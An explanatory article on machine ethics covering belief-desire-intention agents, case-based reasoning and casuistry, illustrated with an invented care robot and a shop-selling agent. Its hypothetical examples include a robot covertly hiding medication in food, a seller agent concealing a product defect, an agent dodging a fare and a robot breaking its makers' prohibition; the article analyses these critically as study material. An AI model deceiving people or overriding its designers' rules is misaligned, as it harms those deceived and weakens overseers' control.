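# Case-based and belief-desire-intention architectures for moral decisions in artificial agents

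## What are BDI agents, case-based reasoning and casuistry?

Machine ethics, a field between philosophy and artificial intelligence, studies how machines whose choices can help or harm people might take moral considerations into account. Some designs place moral judgement inside a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that acts by updating its beliefs, choosing among its desires and committing to plans, which are its intentions. Others use case-based reasoning (CBR), in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar solved problem, reusing and revising that solution, and storing the result. CBR resembles casuistry, a much older method in moral philosophy that starts from clear cases and moves by comparison to harder ones. A few programs store moral cases inside a BDI agent.

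An invented example can illustrate all three ideas. A care robot works in the flat of Mrs Adler, who is 79 and lives alone. At eight each morning it brings her a blood-pressure tablet. Today she pushes the tray away and says the tablets make her dizzy. She is lucid. One missed dose will do her little harm, but a week of missed doses might harm her. A nurse is on call. The robot could take the tray away, try again later, ring the nurse, or crush the tablet into her porridge without telling her.

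### Intention as commitment

The BDI design goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman's book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman rejected the view, then held by most philosophers, that an intention can be reduced to beliefs and desires. On that view, intending to catch the early train is just wanting to be in town by nine and believing that the train will get you there. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) summarises Bratman's alternative: an intention is a partial plan that the agent is committed to carrying out, and it has a role that beliefs and desires can't fill alone. A woman who has decided on the early train may still want to sleep in, but she has stopped weighing the two options and is now thinking about the alarm clock and the ticket.

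Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff, of the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute, tested their ideas on air traffic control, where the wind can change while a program is still computing the best landing order. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff 1995) presents this as a dilemma. A program that follows classical decision theory chooses again whenever the world changes, which takes time and may yield an answer that is already out of date. An ordinary program runs to the end whatever happens, and may carry out a plan that no longer makes sense. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the chosen course of action as a separate part of the program's state, called the intention, and to reconsider it only when something significant has changed. They were trying this out at Sydney airport in a system called OASIS. Its agent for sequencing arrivals kept its schedule until all the aircraft had landed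 or it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time, so a shift in the wind alone did not trigger a recalculation.

In BDI agents, "belief" and "desire" are names for data. A belief may be a variable, a database entry or a logical expression, and it may be false. Desires may conflict with one another, but intentions must not, as Agiollo and Omicini (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*.

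### The BDI loop

A BDI agent repeats the same cycle. The steps below, illustrated with Mrs Adler, combine the main loop of the 1995 paper with Agiollo and Omicini's account of sensing and belief revision.

1. **Perceive.** The speech recogniser reports a refusal and the word "dizzy". The tray camera reports that the tablet is still there.
2. **Revise beliefs.** The robot adds "she refused the 8:00 dose" and "she complains of dizziness" to its beliefs, and deletes the expectation that she would take the tablet at eight.
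3. **Generate options.** The refusal is an event, and the robot searches its plan library, the stored recipes from which it picks a way to reach a goal, for plans that this event triggers. Each plan has a triggering event, a precondition that must hold before the plan can run, and a body of actions and subgoals. Say that three plans fit: ask about the complaint and try again in an hour (precondition: only one refusal so far), ring the nurse (precondition: the nurse is reachable), or record the refusal and leave.
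4. **Select a plan.** Some rule of choice has to pick among them. If the programmer ranked the plans from least to most intrusive after a first refusal, with bare recording as a fallback, the robot picks "ask and try again".
5. **Commit.** The chosen plan goes onto the intention structure. From now on it shapes other choices: the robot can't also plan to be at the pharmacy at nine.
6. **Act.** The robot carries out the next action that is due, here a question about the dizziness.
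7. **Reconsider.** The robot drops whatever it believes it has achieved and whatever it believes has become impossible, then starts again. If Mrs Adler refuses a second time at nine, the precondition for another attempt fails, and "ring the nurse" moves up.

Agiollo and Omicini note that in most BDI systems, the agent chooses among sequences of actions that a programmer wrote beforehand, rather than inventing plans while it runs. For example, such an agent won't consider making porridge if nobody has written a plan for it.

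Most of the moral interest lies in the last step, in how stubbornly the agent keeps its intentions. Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies in a branching-time logic, where each moment has several possible futures. Let φ stand for "Mrs Adler has taken the tablet". BEL(φ) means that the agent believes φ, GOAL(φ) that it has φ as a goal, and "optional ◇φ" that φ eventually comes true in at least one possible future. Under each strategy, an agent that intends φ keeps the intention until the condition in the middle column holds.

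| Strategy | The agent keeps the intention until | For the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | It goes on until it believes that she has taken the tablet |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ) | It also stops if it believes that there is no way left to get her to take it |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◇φ) | It also stops if getting her to take it is no longer among its goals |

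A refusal alone does not make a blind or single-minded robot drop its intention. As long as nagging might work, getting her to take the tablet is still achievable and the intention stands. Only the open-minded robot can drop the intention *because* she said no, and only if its design includes some way of turning a refusal into a change of goal, which the logic does not specify. Rao and Georgeff prove, using the axiom that no intention lasts forever, that a blindly committed agent will eventually *believe* it has succeeded. To prove that it actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, and they grant that real agents will often fall short of that. If she hid the tablet behind a cushion and the robot believed she had swallowed it, it would drop its intention just as if she had.

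The same logic separates what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. A patient may believe that pain always comes with having a tooth filled, and still intend the filling without intending the pain. Formally, an agent intends only what is true in every one of its intended worlds, and some of those worlds can lack the pain even though the agent believes the pain is certain. The patient can still act on that belief and pack a painkiller. Moral philosophers have long argued about whether the difference between intended and foreseen harm matters. A BDI agent can represent that difference. For example, the robot that rings the nurse foresees that Mrs Adler will be cross but doesn't intend it.

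BDI agents appeal to designers mainly because the program stores the reasons for an action as separate, readable items. Rao and Georgeff expected this to help systems communicate with people and to make them easier to build, maintain and verify. They had some evidence on maintenance from an air-combat simulator, where changing the pilots' tactics took two months when the tactics were FORTRAN rules and less than a day once they were plans. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) adds that investigators of an accident or near miss want to know what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. Mrs Adler's nurse could see that the robot rang because it believed that Mrs Adler had refused twice and that a nurse was reachable. But she could not tell from this whether Mrs Adler had really refused, because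 the speech recogniser might have misheard her.

### The four steps of case-based reasoning

A BDI agent of this kind needs someone to write its plans in advance, while CBR requires less foresight. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, introduce it with the example of a physician who sees a new patient, remembers a similar one he treated two weeks ago, and starts from the earlier diagnosis and treatment. Their division of the process into four steps (retrieve, reuse, revise, retain) became standard. Suppose the care robot has a case base, a stored collection of decided cases, from its work with other patients.

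In the *retrieve* step, the robot describes the new situation by its features (a refusal, a lucid patient, a complaint about a side effect, little harm from one missed dose) and looks for the stored case that fits best. It might match the wrong features. Aamodt and Plaza's physician should be reminded of an earlier patient by the symptoms, not by the colour of the patient's hair. The robot's case base might hold a morning when Mrs Adler refused her breakfast, which is useless here even though the person, room and hour are the same. A better match is the case of Mr Brandt, who turned down a painkiller because it made him drowsy. Some programs compare descriptions feature by feature. Others use general knowledge of the field to explain why two cases are alike, which works better but is possible only where such knowledge exists. Researchers have studied retrieval a good deal because it is so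 important, according to the review *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning*.

The simplest kind of reuse copies the old solution, which in Mr Brandt's case was the nurse moving the dose to bedtime. If the differences between the cases matter, the program has to adapt that solution. It can alter the solution itself, for instance by changing "move the dose to bedtime" to "ask whether the dose can move", since a blood-pressure drug may not allow the change. Or it can replay the method that produced the solution: finding out what the patient dislikes about the drug, looking for a schedule that avoids it, and asking whoever has the authority.

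In the *revise* step, someone or something tests the proposed answer and repairs it if it fails. The nurse might accept the later dose but want a blood-pressure reading first. Aamodt and Plaza note that this evaluation usually happens outside the CBR system, by trying the answer in the real world or asking a teacher, and that the results of a medical treatment may take months to appear. Until then, the system can store the case and mark it as not yet evaluated.

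In the *retain* step, the robot stores the new case with its features, solution and perhaps the reasons for that solution, and indexes it so that later searches can find it. Failures are also worth keeping as warnings.

Case-based reasoning (CBR) is attractive for ethics because it can work where nobody has a theory. The first CBR system in regular industrial use, at Lockheed in Palo Alto, helped staff load an autoclave, a large oven for curing aircraft parts. The parts needed different heating, and there were always more of them than would fit in one load. Only a few experienced people knew how to combine them, and they had no general theory to teach others, so the system stored their successful and unsuccessful loads. At a General Dynamics shipyard, engineers first wrote rules for fitting valves in awkward spots, found the rules brittle and hard to maintain, and switched to cases. Moral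 philosophers haven't agreed on a theory either, but people still settle many moral questions.

I wouldn't push the parallel too far, though.

The autoclave crew had no theory, but they could open the door and see whether the parts had cured. A moral decision can't be checked this way. If the robot had hidden the tablet in the porridge, Mrs Adler's blood pressure would have fallen, and a system that measured success by blood pressure would have stored the deception as a solved case to reuse with other patients.

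### Casuistry

Casuists reasoned from cases for centuries before computers were programmed to do so. Their method fell into disrepute in the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit confessors for finding an excuse for every sin. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin tried to restore its reputation in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both men had worked with the American commission that drew up ethical guidelines for research on human subjects in the 1970s. They reported that its members largely agreed on which kinds of research were acceptable but disagreed about which principles made them acceptable. Jonsen and Toulmin took this as a sign that moral certainty, where people have it, often attaches to particular cases.

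Their version of casuistry begins with paradigm cases, in which the right answer is hardly in dispute. If a lucid adult turns down a pill that she could miss without much harm, she should be left alone. If a delirious patient refuses the drug keeping him alive, someone should get help at once. The casuist then sorts other cases into a taxonomy, grouping them by the kind of moral issue they raise and ordering them by how far they are from the paradigms. Mrs Adler's case this morning is close to the first paradigm. After six refused doses and a night of confusion, it would be somewhere between the two.

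To decide which paradigm a case falls under, the casuist argues from its circumstances: who is acting, what they are doing, when, where, why and by what means. Each circumstance can strengthen or weaken the argument for applying a paradigm. When a patient refuses a drug, for example, having a reason counts towards respecting her refusal, but having given the same reason yesterday for refusing a different drug might count slightly against it. The conclusion is a presumption, which a new circumstance can overturn. Critics object that this gives too much discretion to whoever picks the paradigms.

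Casuistry resembles CBR but chooses and uses cases differently. Any solved problem can go into a case base, whereas a casuist's paradigm is chosen because people already agree about it. A CBR program may also rely on a similarity score, where a casuist has to give an argument. Some CBR programs are closer to casuistry. Aamodt and Plaza describe HYPO, a legal program from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts. It uses precedents (decided cases that support or require a decision in a new one) to build and assess arguments for both parties to a dispute, and doesn't aim at a single answer.

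### Explicit ethical agents and their moral content

Whether any of this makes a machine ethical depends on what "ethical" means. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a classification of four kinds of agent in 2006 and restated it for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* in 2009. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have moral consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and reasons with them. A full ethical agent also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, and the standard example is a normal adult human.

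A medicine dispenser that physically can't release two doses at once is an implicit ethical agent. The care robot becomes an explicit one only if it treats Mrs Adler's refusal as a moral consideration that it can weigh against the harm of a missed dose. Neither a BDI loop nor a CBR cycle guarantees this. The loop above treated the refusal as an event that triggers plans, and it would have worked the same way with "hide the tablet in food" in the plan library. A case base from a ward where the staff bully patients will return bullying as the solution, however closely the cases match. The designer, the nurse or the author of the cases has to supply the moral content, and the architecture determines where it goes and how easily anyone can check it.

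Moor leaned towards principles, writing that an explicit agent has general rules of conduct which it interprets to fit the situation. On a strict reading, that would exclude a program that has only cases. But he was open to machines that acquire their ethics by training, and he also described explicit agents more loosely, as able to identify and process ethical information and use it to make sensitive decisions. A case-based program can fit this looser description.

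Moor thought the best test of such a machine was to ask it to justify its decisions, because people disagree too much about ethics for their verdicts to serve as the standard. A BDI agent can give the beliefs and goals behind its plan, and a case-based agent can cite a precedent and explain how it resembles the current case. Passing the test would still not give the robot a right to decide. In Moor's example, a machine is perfectly competent to choose a person's next meal, but she would rather choose it herself. Mrs Adler might likewise prefer to make her own decisions about her tablets.

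## Where does moral judgement enter a BDI agent's reasoning?

Suppose the care robot's plan library contains a plan for hiding Mrs Adler's tablet in her porridge. The designer could delete it, which would make the robot an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense. If the designer wants the robot to reason about the matter, she must choose where moral judgement enters the BDI loop. She could constrain the robot's desires so that getting Mrs Adler to take the tablet by any means never becomes a goal. She could instead have the robot rank its plans, with deceptive ones near the bottom. The robot could judge each action just before committing to it. Or it could hold a rule against covert medication and work out, each time, whether to obey it.

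*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) describes an architecture from 1999 that added values to an agent's beliefs and goals. Beliefs represented what the agent knew, goals what it wanted and values what it liked. The values helped the agent choose among candidate actions, a step that the standard BDI model leaves mostly open. Helder Coelho and António Carlos da Rocha Costa later argued that working out how to achieve goals isn't enough for moral conduct, and proposed adding a moral layer and an emotional layer to the BDI layer.

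### From the world to a rightful action

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, leave emotions out because they want an agent that can justify its behaviour by citing values, rules and principles. Their model, a chain of four processes, places moral judgement after the agent has worked out what it could do and before it commits to anything.

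| Process | Takes in | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The state of the world | Beliefs and desires |
| Evaluation | Beliefs, desires and the known actions, each with its conditions and consequences | Desirable actions and feasible actions |
| Goodness | Beliefs, desires, known actions, value supports and moral rules | Moral actions |
| Rightness | Desirable, feasible and moral actions, ethical principles and a ranking of those principles | Rightful actions |

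The awareness process is ordinary BDI perception. In the evaluation process, an action counts as feasible if the agent believes its conditions hold, and as desirable if the agent desires the action or one of its consequences. Hiding the tablet would pass both tests, since the robot can do it and the tablet gets swallowed.

The goodness process draws on two stores of moral knowledge. A *value support* ties an action, in a given situation, to the name of a moral value. Cointe and colleagues write the idea that giving to the poor is generous as

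⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

where α is any agent. This does not yet make generosity good. For that the agent needs a *moral rule*, which attaches a verdict such as "moral" or "immoral" to an action or a value in a given situation. The rule that being honest with a liar is quite good looks like this:

⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

The blank means the rule covers any action that supports honesty. For the care robot, a designer might write that hiding a tablet in food goes against honesty and supports health, and add rules that going against honesty is immoral and supporting health is moral. The porridge plan then gets both labels, moral and immoral, and the goodness process passes both on.

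An *ethical principle* determines what to do with such labels. It is a function that takes an action, together with what the agent can do, wants and considers moral, and returns true or false. An agent can hold several principles and rank them. Cointe and colleagues call the value supports and moral rules a theory of the good, and the ranked principles a theory of the right. In their example, a starving orphan steals an apple. The theft is immoral by most theories of the good but acceptable by some theories of the right. Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017), in *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d’un agent BDI*, a longer French version, add that the theft stops being right if the orphan could have got the apple honestly. Having that alternative doesn't change how immoral the theft is.

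The ranking matters most when principles disagree. In an example from the 2016 paper, a host is hiding a fugitive from a killer, who asks where the man is and threatens the host. The host can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer. His moral rules are to prevent murders and not to lie, and he wants no trouble with the killer. He knows three principles:

- *Some motive*: do what is possible and has at least one moral rule or desire in its favour.
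- *No broken rule*: avoid anything that a moral rule forbids.
- *Double effect*: cause harm only as an unintended side effect of an acceptable act, never as the means, and only for a grave enough reason.

All three actions satisfy "some motive". Only refusing satisfies "no broken rule", because telling the truth breaks the rule about murder and lying breaks the rule about lies. Cointe and colleagues count telling the truth and refusing as satisfying double effect, and lying as failing it. If the host ranks double effect first and "no broken rule" second, the first principle rules out lying and the second rules out telling the truth, which leaves refusing. If he considered only double effect, he would face a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing.

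Cointe and colleagues state the double-effect verdicts without deriving them, and it's far from obvious that betraying a guest to his killer satisfies that doctrine. In the model, a principle is whatever function the programmer writes under its name. (The 2017 version drops double effect from the example, and refusing still wins.)

### An ethical trader

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management*, built this model into BDI agents that buy and sell shares on a simulated market. Their desires come from a simple speculative strategy. The agents want to buy a share when its average price over the last twenty minutes is above its average over the last forty, and to sell it otherwise. They do the reverse when the price is unusually far from its average.

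The agents' moral knowledge concerns one value, the environment, with three subvalues: promoting renewable energy, environmental reporting and fighting climate change. Trading shares in a producer of nuclear power goes against promoting renewable energy but supports fighting climate change. Trading shares in a company with an FSC label, a certificate for responsible forestry, supports environmental reporting. A moral rule makes it moral to act in line with the value of the environment. The agents believe that the energy company EDF produces nuclear power and that Legrand, which makes electrical equipment, has the FSC label. They therefore infer that trading Legrand shares is moral and that trading EDF shares is both moral and immoral.

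Suppose the share prices of Legrand, EDF and the hotel group Accor are all rising, and the agent has cash and wants to buy all three. It has no moral rule about Accor. Each of its three principles requires an action to be possible and not immoral. The table lists their further requirements, with the most preferred principle on the left.

| Share | Moral label | Desirable and moral | Desirable | Moral and not undesirable |
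|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legrand | Moral | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accor | None | No | Yes | No |
| EDF | Moral and immoral | No | No | No |

The agent buys Legrand, the only share that satisfies its favourite principle. The rightness process passes this action to the usual BDI deliberation step, which makes it an intention. If the agent could not trade Legrand, it would buy Accor. It would not buy EDF under any of the principles.

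The conflict over EDF is between two parts of the same value, and the agent does not weigh one against the other. Every principle rejects an action labelled immoral, so the climate argument for nuclear power has no effect. A designer who wanted it to count would have to write another principle.

The simulation results matched the predictions of this reasoning. In the 2017 experiment, ten ethical agents and ten plain speculators traded four shares, while fifty other agents placed random orders to keep the market active. Over ten thirty-minute runs, Cointe and colleagues counted 52,416 trades, of which none were in EDF and 25,232 were in Legrand. The ethical agents traded other shares for profit when no moral trade was available.

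One result is ethically odd. The agents start with random portfolios, and in the earlier run the number of EDF shares held by an ethical agent never changed. An investor who objects to nuclear power would probably want to sell those shares, but the agent cannot, because selling also counts as trading.

The experiment shows that the program follows its rules. Cointe and colleagues do not report how often the plain speculators chose Legrand, so readers cannot tell how much of Legrand's share of trades was due to the moral rule. They also leave open how much the agents' ethics reduces returns. The programmers supplied the values and rules, adapting them from online material by organisations concerned with ethical investment.

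The authors also note that the model has no degrees of rightfulness, that they haven't tried it with uncertain consequences, and that it judges only immediate actions. This last limit is awkward in an agent that commits to plans, because picking up a tablet, crushing it and stirring the porridge could each pass on its own even if the plan as a whole should not.

### Judging another agent

Cointe and colleagues designed the process so that an agent could also apply it to someone else's behaviour. They illustrate it with a small program about Robin Hood, who can give, court, tax, steal or wait. He wants to court Marian and to steal from the rich. A rule says that generosity towards the poor is moral, and Paul is the only poor person he knows of. His favourite principle requires an action that is possible, desirable and moral, and he has none. His next principle favours a moral act that he has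 no desire to perform, so he gives to Paul.

The trading agents rank these principles differently, putting a desirable act that isn't immoral ahead of a moral act that satisfies no desire. If Robin used their ranking with his own moral rule, he would court Marian or steal from Prince John.

Now Little John gives to Peter, and Robin judges him. In a *blind* judgement, Robin knows only what Little John did, so he uses his own beliefs, rules and principles. Robin's own rightful action was giving to Paul, so he judges Little John unethical for doing something else. This standard is harsh because Little John fails only by not doing what Robin ranks highest. Robin believes that Peter is rich, but none of his rules makes it immoral to give to a rich man.

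In a *partially informed* judgement, the judge uses some of the other agent's knowledge. Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. When Robin judges the gift using those beliefs and his own ethics, he finds it ethical, so the two men disagreed about the facts and not about morality. A judge can also use the other agent's values and moral rules, as when a layperson judges a doctor by the medical code, or the other agent's principles and their ranking.

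In a *fully informed* judgement, Robin uses all of Little John's beliefs, desires and moral knowledge instead of his own. He can then check whether Little John lives up to his own ethics, such as one he has publicly declared. An agent that consistently follows bad ethics would also pass that check, so Robin still has to compare the result with his own verdict.

The Robin Hood program is a proof of concept. The programmers entered the beliefs by hand, and Cointe and colleagues leave open how one agent would find out what another believes. In the market simulations, the agents judged only themselves. A later paper, *Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, models agents that use the judgement process to form images of one another's ethical behaviour as a basis for cooperation.

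### Norms that become desires

Cointe and colleagues' agents have their moral knowledge from the start. Tufiş and Ganascia's *Normative rational agents* deals with an agent that meets a new norm while it is running, and the norm enters through the agent's desires. A norm here is an obligation, prohibition or permission, with conditions for when it starts and expires, a sanction for breaking it and a reward for keeping it.

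Suppose the care robot receives the message "Tell the family whenever she misses a dose." Tufiş and Ganascia assume that such messages come from a trusted authority. The robot stores the norm as in force but not yet adopted. Once it believes that the norm's starting condition holds and its expiry condition doesn't, it creates an active instance of the norm. It then checks this instance against the other active norms and its current intentions.

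The agent checks the plans that could fulfil the new obligation. If every plan would bring about something forbidden or undo something obligatory, the obligation is *strongly inconsistent* with the existing norms. This would happen if the robot were also forbidden to share Mrs Adler's medical details with relatives. If at least one plan avoids the clash, the obligation is *weakly consistent*, and if all of them do, it is *strongly consistent*. "Tell someone whenever she misses a dose" would be weakly consistent, because the robot could tell the nurse instead of a relative.

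A norm that passes becomes a desire to bring about what the norm requires or avoid what it forbids, and the rest of the BDI loop runs as before. If there is a conflict, the agent groups the possible actions into the largest sets it can carry out without contradiction, predicts the consequences of each set, and rejects the one with the worst consequence. It may break the new norm or an old one.

The only demonstration is an episode from "The Robot and the Baby", a short story by the computer scientist John McCarthy. A household robot, R781, works for Eliza, an alcoholic who neglects her baby, Travis. Its makers have forbidden it to love babies. Travis won't eat, and R781 tells Eliza that he may die without love. She snaps that the robot should love him itself. R781 takes this as an obligation, which conflicts with the prohibition. One set of actions is to love, feed and heal Travis, and the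 other is only to not love him. R781's beliefs include one that withholding love has worse consequences, so it breaks the prohibition.

Tufiş and Ganascia wrote into the program's beliefs that a baby's life matters more than a design rule. Most readers will agree with the robot, but the program did not work out that comparison itself. Their trust in the sender is also risky, because Eliza was brushing the robot off and the agent cannot check whether she is fit to give such an order or whether she meant it.

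In *A Normative Extension for the BDI Agent Model*, Tufiş and Ganascia (2014) implemented the agent and the scenario on an existing BDI platform, with the norms and the values of consequences in a separate file. They say it's hard to imagine an evaluation of the architecture, and they report no measured test.

Boissier and colleagues take the opposite view of norms and desires. In the design they sketch, each belief, desire, norm and value gives rise to arguments that can attack or support one another. A norm can count against a plan or another norm, but never against a desire, since the law shouldn't dictate what anyone wants. On this view, the care robot could still want Mrs Adler to take her tablet while a norm ruled out the porridge. The importance of a value can also depend on the situation. In their example, an agent that monitors a patient always cares about honesty, but treats the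 patient's privacy as important only while the patient isn't endangering his own health.

### Choosing a plan, and breaking a norm on purpose

Ethics can also enter where the agent picks a plan from its library. Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, a workshop paper from 2026, do this with an idea that they take from Stephen Cranefield and colleagues (2017). Each plan carries *valuings*, short descriptions of what is good or bad about it, such as "fast", "sustainable" or "medium cost". The agent's *values* are broader, for instance a concern for the public good, and they shape its *preferences* between sets of valuings. If val(p) stands for the valuings of plan p, and pref(v, w) means that the agent prefers v to w, the rule for choosing is

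best(p) ≡ ¬∃p′ : pref(val(p′), val(p))

A plan is among the best if the agent prefers no other available plan to it. The preferences need not be numerical or cover every pair of plans. When values favour different plans and the designer has stated no preference, several plans can be among the best, and the platform picks one by its usual default, which has nothing to do with morality. That default may therefore settle a moral conflict that the designer didn't foresee.

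Winikoff and colleagues use this mechanism to let an agent decide whether to obey a norm. In their example, an agent has to get to work by walking, driving, sharing a ride or taking public transport. A passenger on public transport must have a valid ticket or pay a fine. Winikoff and colleagues turn this norm into a goal with three plans: travel without a ticket, buy one, or do nothing because the norm doesn't apply. Each plan has its own valuings. For example, travelling without a ticket carries the expected fine and a loss of reputation. The designer links the goal to the point in the travel plan where the agent could still buy a ticket, so the agent considers the drawbacks of obeying and of disobeying when it compares public transport with driving.

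The agent prefers faster options and, if two are equally fast, the cheaper one. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, so public transport counts as being as fast as the car. On the paper's cost scale, a shared ride costs 3, driving 2, the expected fine 1.5 and a ticket 1. The agent multiplies the ticket price by a weight that represents its attitude to spending on the public good. The table shows what the agent did on a trip too long to walk.

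| The agent's situation | Weight on the ticket price | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't value sustainability, has a car | Irrelevant | Drives |
| Doesn't value sustainability, has no car | Irrelevant | Shares a ride |
| Values sustainability, ticket norm doesn't apply | Irrelevant | Takes public transport |
| Values sustainability | 0.5 | Takes public transport and buys a ticket |
| Values sustainability | 2 | Takes public transport without a ticket |
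| Values sustainability, has a car, driving is now cheaper | 1 | Drives |

With a weight of 0.5, the agent perceives the ticket's cost as 0.5 and buys the ticket. With a weight of 2, it perceives the cost as 2, which is more than the expected fine, and dodges the fare. The decision changes at a weight of 1.5, so an agent with no particular feeling for the public good (a weight of 1) still pays, but only because the expected fine is higher than the fare. The loss of reputation has no effect because the preferences compare only speed and cost.

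In this example, the agent counts only the penalty against fare-dodging. An agent that treats norms this way would medicate Mrs Adler covertly if the penalty were small enough and the benefit large enough, whereas Cointe and colleagues' trader refuses an immoral trade whatever the profit. The framework doesn't require this treatment of norms, since a designer could write a preference that ranks every deceitful plan below every honest one. Winikoff and colleagues leave such choices to whoever sets up the agent. The designer supplies the valuings from knowledge of the field, and each agent can have its own preferences.

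In the authors' comparison, earlier norm-aware agents were more limited. One design added goals for obligations and suppressed plans for prohibitions, so its agents could not knowingly break a norm. Agents in other designs could, but only on a modified BDI platform. None of the seven approaches compared could add a step, such as buying a ticket, to comply with a norm. The new method runs on existing platforms, and the authors show that adding a norm about reduced fares takes only small changes to the old code. Their evidence consists of worked examples like the one above. They have not yet built a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down.

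They also report that their method has trouble with norms that prohibit a state of affairs rather than an action. It can handle "must not make phone calls on the train", which names an action. To obey "must not be on the train without a ticket", the agent would have to look ahead to see which of its plans lead to that state, and BDI platforms don't do this. Their workaround is to forbid the action that leads to the state, here boarding without a ticket. Many moral prohibitions also describe states of affairs. A designer who wants to make sure that nobody deceives Mrs Adler about her medicine would have to list the ways of deceiving her one by one, such as hiding the tablet in porridge.

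## How does an agent that stores its own moral cases choose an action?

Cointe and colleagues' share trader needs someone to write its values and rules before it starts. A designer who can't foresee every situation might instead let the agent act, find out how the action affected people, and store the episode as a case to consult next time. Ali Reza Honarvar and Nasser Ghasem-Aghaee proposed such an agent, the Casuist BDI-Agent, in 2009. Their conference paper from the same year, *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain*, gives an algorithm based on that design and works through an example in a shop.

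### BDI agents that learned from cases

BDI agents with a case base already existed, but they were not built to make moral decisions. In 1999, researchers were designing some to search the web. In *Creation of Deliberative Agents Using a CBR Model*, Laza Fidalgo and Corchado Rodriguez (2001) wanted to fix what they saw as a basic weakness of BDI agents, which must keep changing their beliefs, desires and intentions but cannot learn from experience.

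In this architecture, a stored case and an intention are the same thing. A case records the agent's starting state, the actions it took, the states it passed through and its final state. A belief is one remembered step, in which an action taken in one state led to another state. An intention is a sequence of such steps, and a desire is a final state that the agent has reached before.

In a new situation, the agent retrieves past cases that contain a similar state and adopts their final states as its desires. If no old case fits closely enough to repeat, it joins steps from several cases into a graph that leads from the present state to those final states. It then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths, to pick the route with the fewest states. The agent can also start partway through an old case. In Laza Fidalgo and Corchado Rodriguez's example, the new situation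 resembles the third state of a case with five actions, so the agent carries out only the last three. A revision step checks whether the expected final state is acceptable, for instance by simulation, and the agent stores the result as a new case.

This method has no way to mark an earlier success as wrong. Suppose the care robot remembers two mornings that ended with a swallowed tablet. On one of them it asked about the dizziness, rang the nurse, moved the dose and offered the tablet again. On the other it crushed the tablet and stirred it into the porridge. The second route is shorter, so the robot takes it. The revision step could stop the robot only if someone had defined an acceptable final state as more than a swallowed tablet. Laza Fidalgo and Corchado Rodriguez intended the method for commercial use. They built a tool that generates such agents and say that a first prototype worked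 on several e-commerce problems.

### What the Casuist BDI-Agent adds

In Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's *case memory*, each case has three parts. The problem describes the environment and the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions at the time. The solution is the action the agent chose. The outcome is a moral score for that action, whereas the earlier agents stored only the state they had reached as the outcome.

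Two other components work with this memory. The *retriever* looks for a case that resembles the present situation, both in the environment and in the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions. The *ethical evaluator* takes the situation, the agent's mental state and the feedback on what the agent did, and returns the score. The agent then goes through this loop:

1. It reads off its current beliefs, desires and intentions and senses the environment and the problem.
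2. It searches the case memory for a similar situation.
3. If it finds a case with an ethical score, it repeats the action from that case.
4. If it finds no case, or finds one with an unethical score, it chooses an action that suits its goals and beliefs.
5. It acts and collects feedback.
6. The evaluator scores the action.
7. The agent stores the problem, the action and the score as a new case.

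The loop is simpler than the full CBR cycle. In step 3, the agent copies the old action without adapting it. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee count step 4 as the "revise" phase, but in that step the agent sets the old case aside and reasons as an ordinary BDI agent would, rather than repairing the old solution.

Besides building one well-behaved agent, they wanted to produce a concrete code of ethics for a particular trade. They thought the applied ethics written by philosophers was too abstract to compare with what a machine does in such a trade, so they proposed simulating the trade with several agents, letting one of them collect cases, and treating its filled memory as the code. Other designers could use the code to assess their own agents, or build it into a machine that would then be an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense.

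### The shop

The agent in the example is a seller, either a robot behind a counter or software in an online shop. It has details of its stock, a list of basic actions, and only one goal, which is to increase its income. A human buyer wants item X, with properties a, b and c, but the shop has only X′, with properties a, b and d. For example, the buyer might want a blue wool jumper that is machine washable, when the shop has only a blue wool jumper that isn't.

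The agent finds no similar case in its memory, so it chooses by its goal of selling the jumper, which it is more likely to achieve if it keeps quiet about the washing. The customer buys the jumper and later sends feedback. The evaluator turns this feedback into numbers on a scale where "none" is 0, "very low" 0.2, "low" 0.4, "average" 0.6, "high" 0.8 and "very high" 1. The customer's pleasure was average and lasted an average time. The displeasure was high but lasted only a short time, so its duration counts as "low".

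The score is a sum over everyone whom the action affects:

score = Σ (pleasure × its duration) − Σ (displeasure × its duration)

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee count only the buyer, to keep the example simple, so the sale scores 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36 − 0.32 = 0.04. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into five equal bands called "full unethical", "unethical", "so so", "ethical" and "full ethical". The score falls in the lowest band. The agent stores the episode, and they draw from it the rule that concealing facts about an item to sell more is fully unethical.

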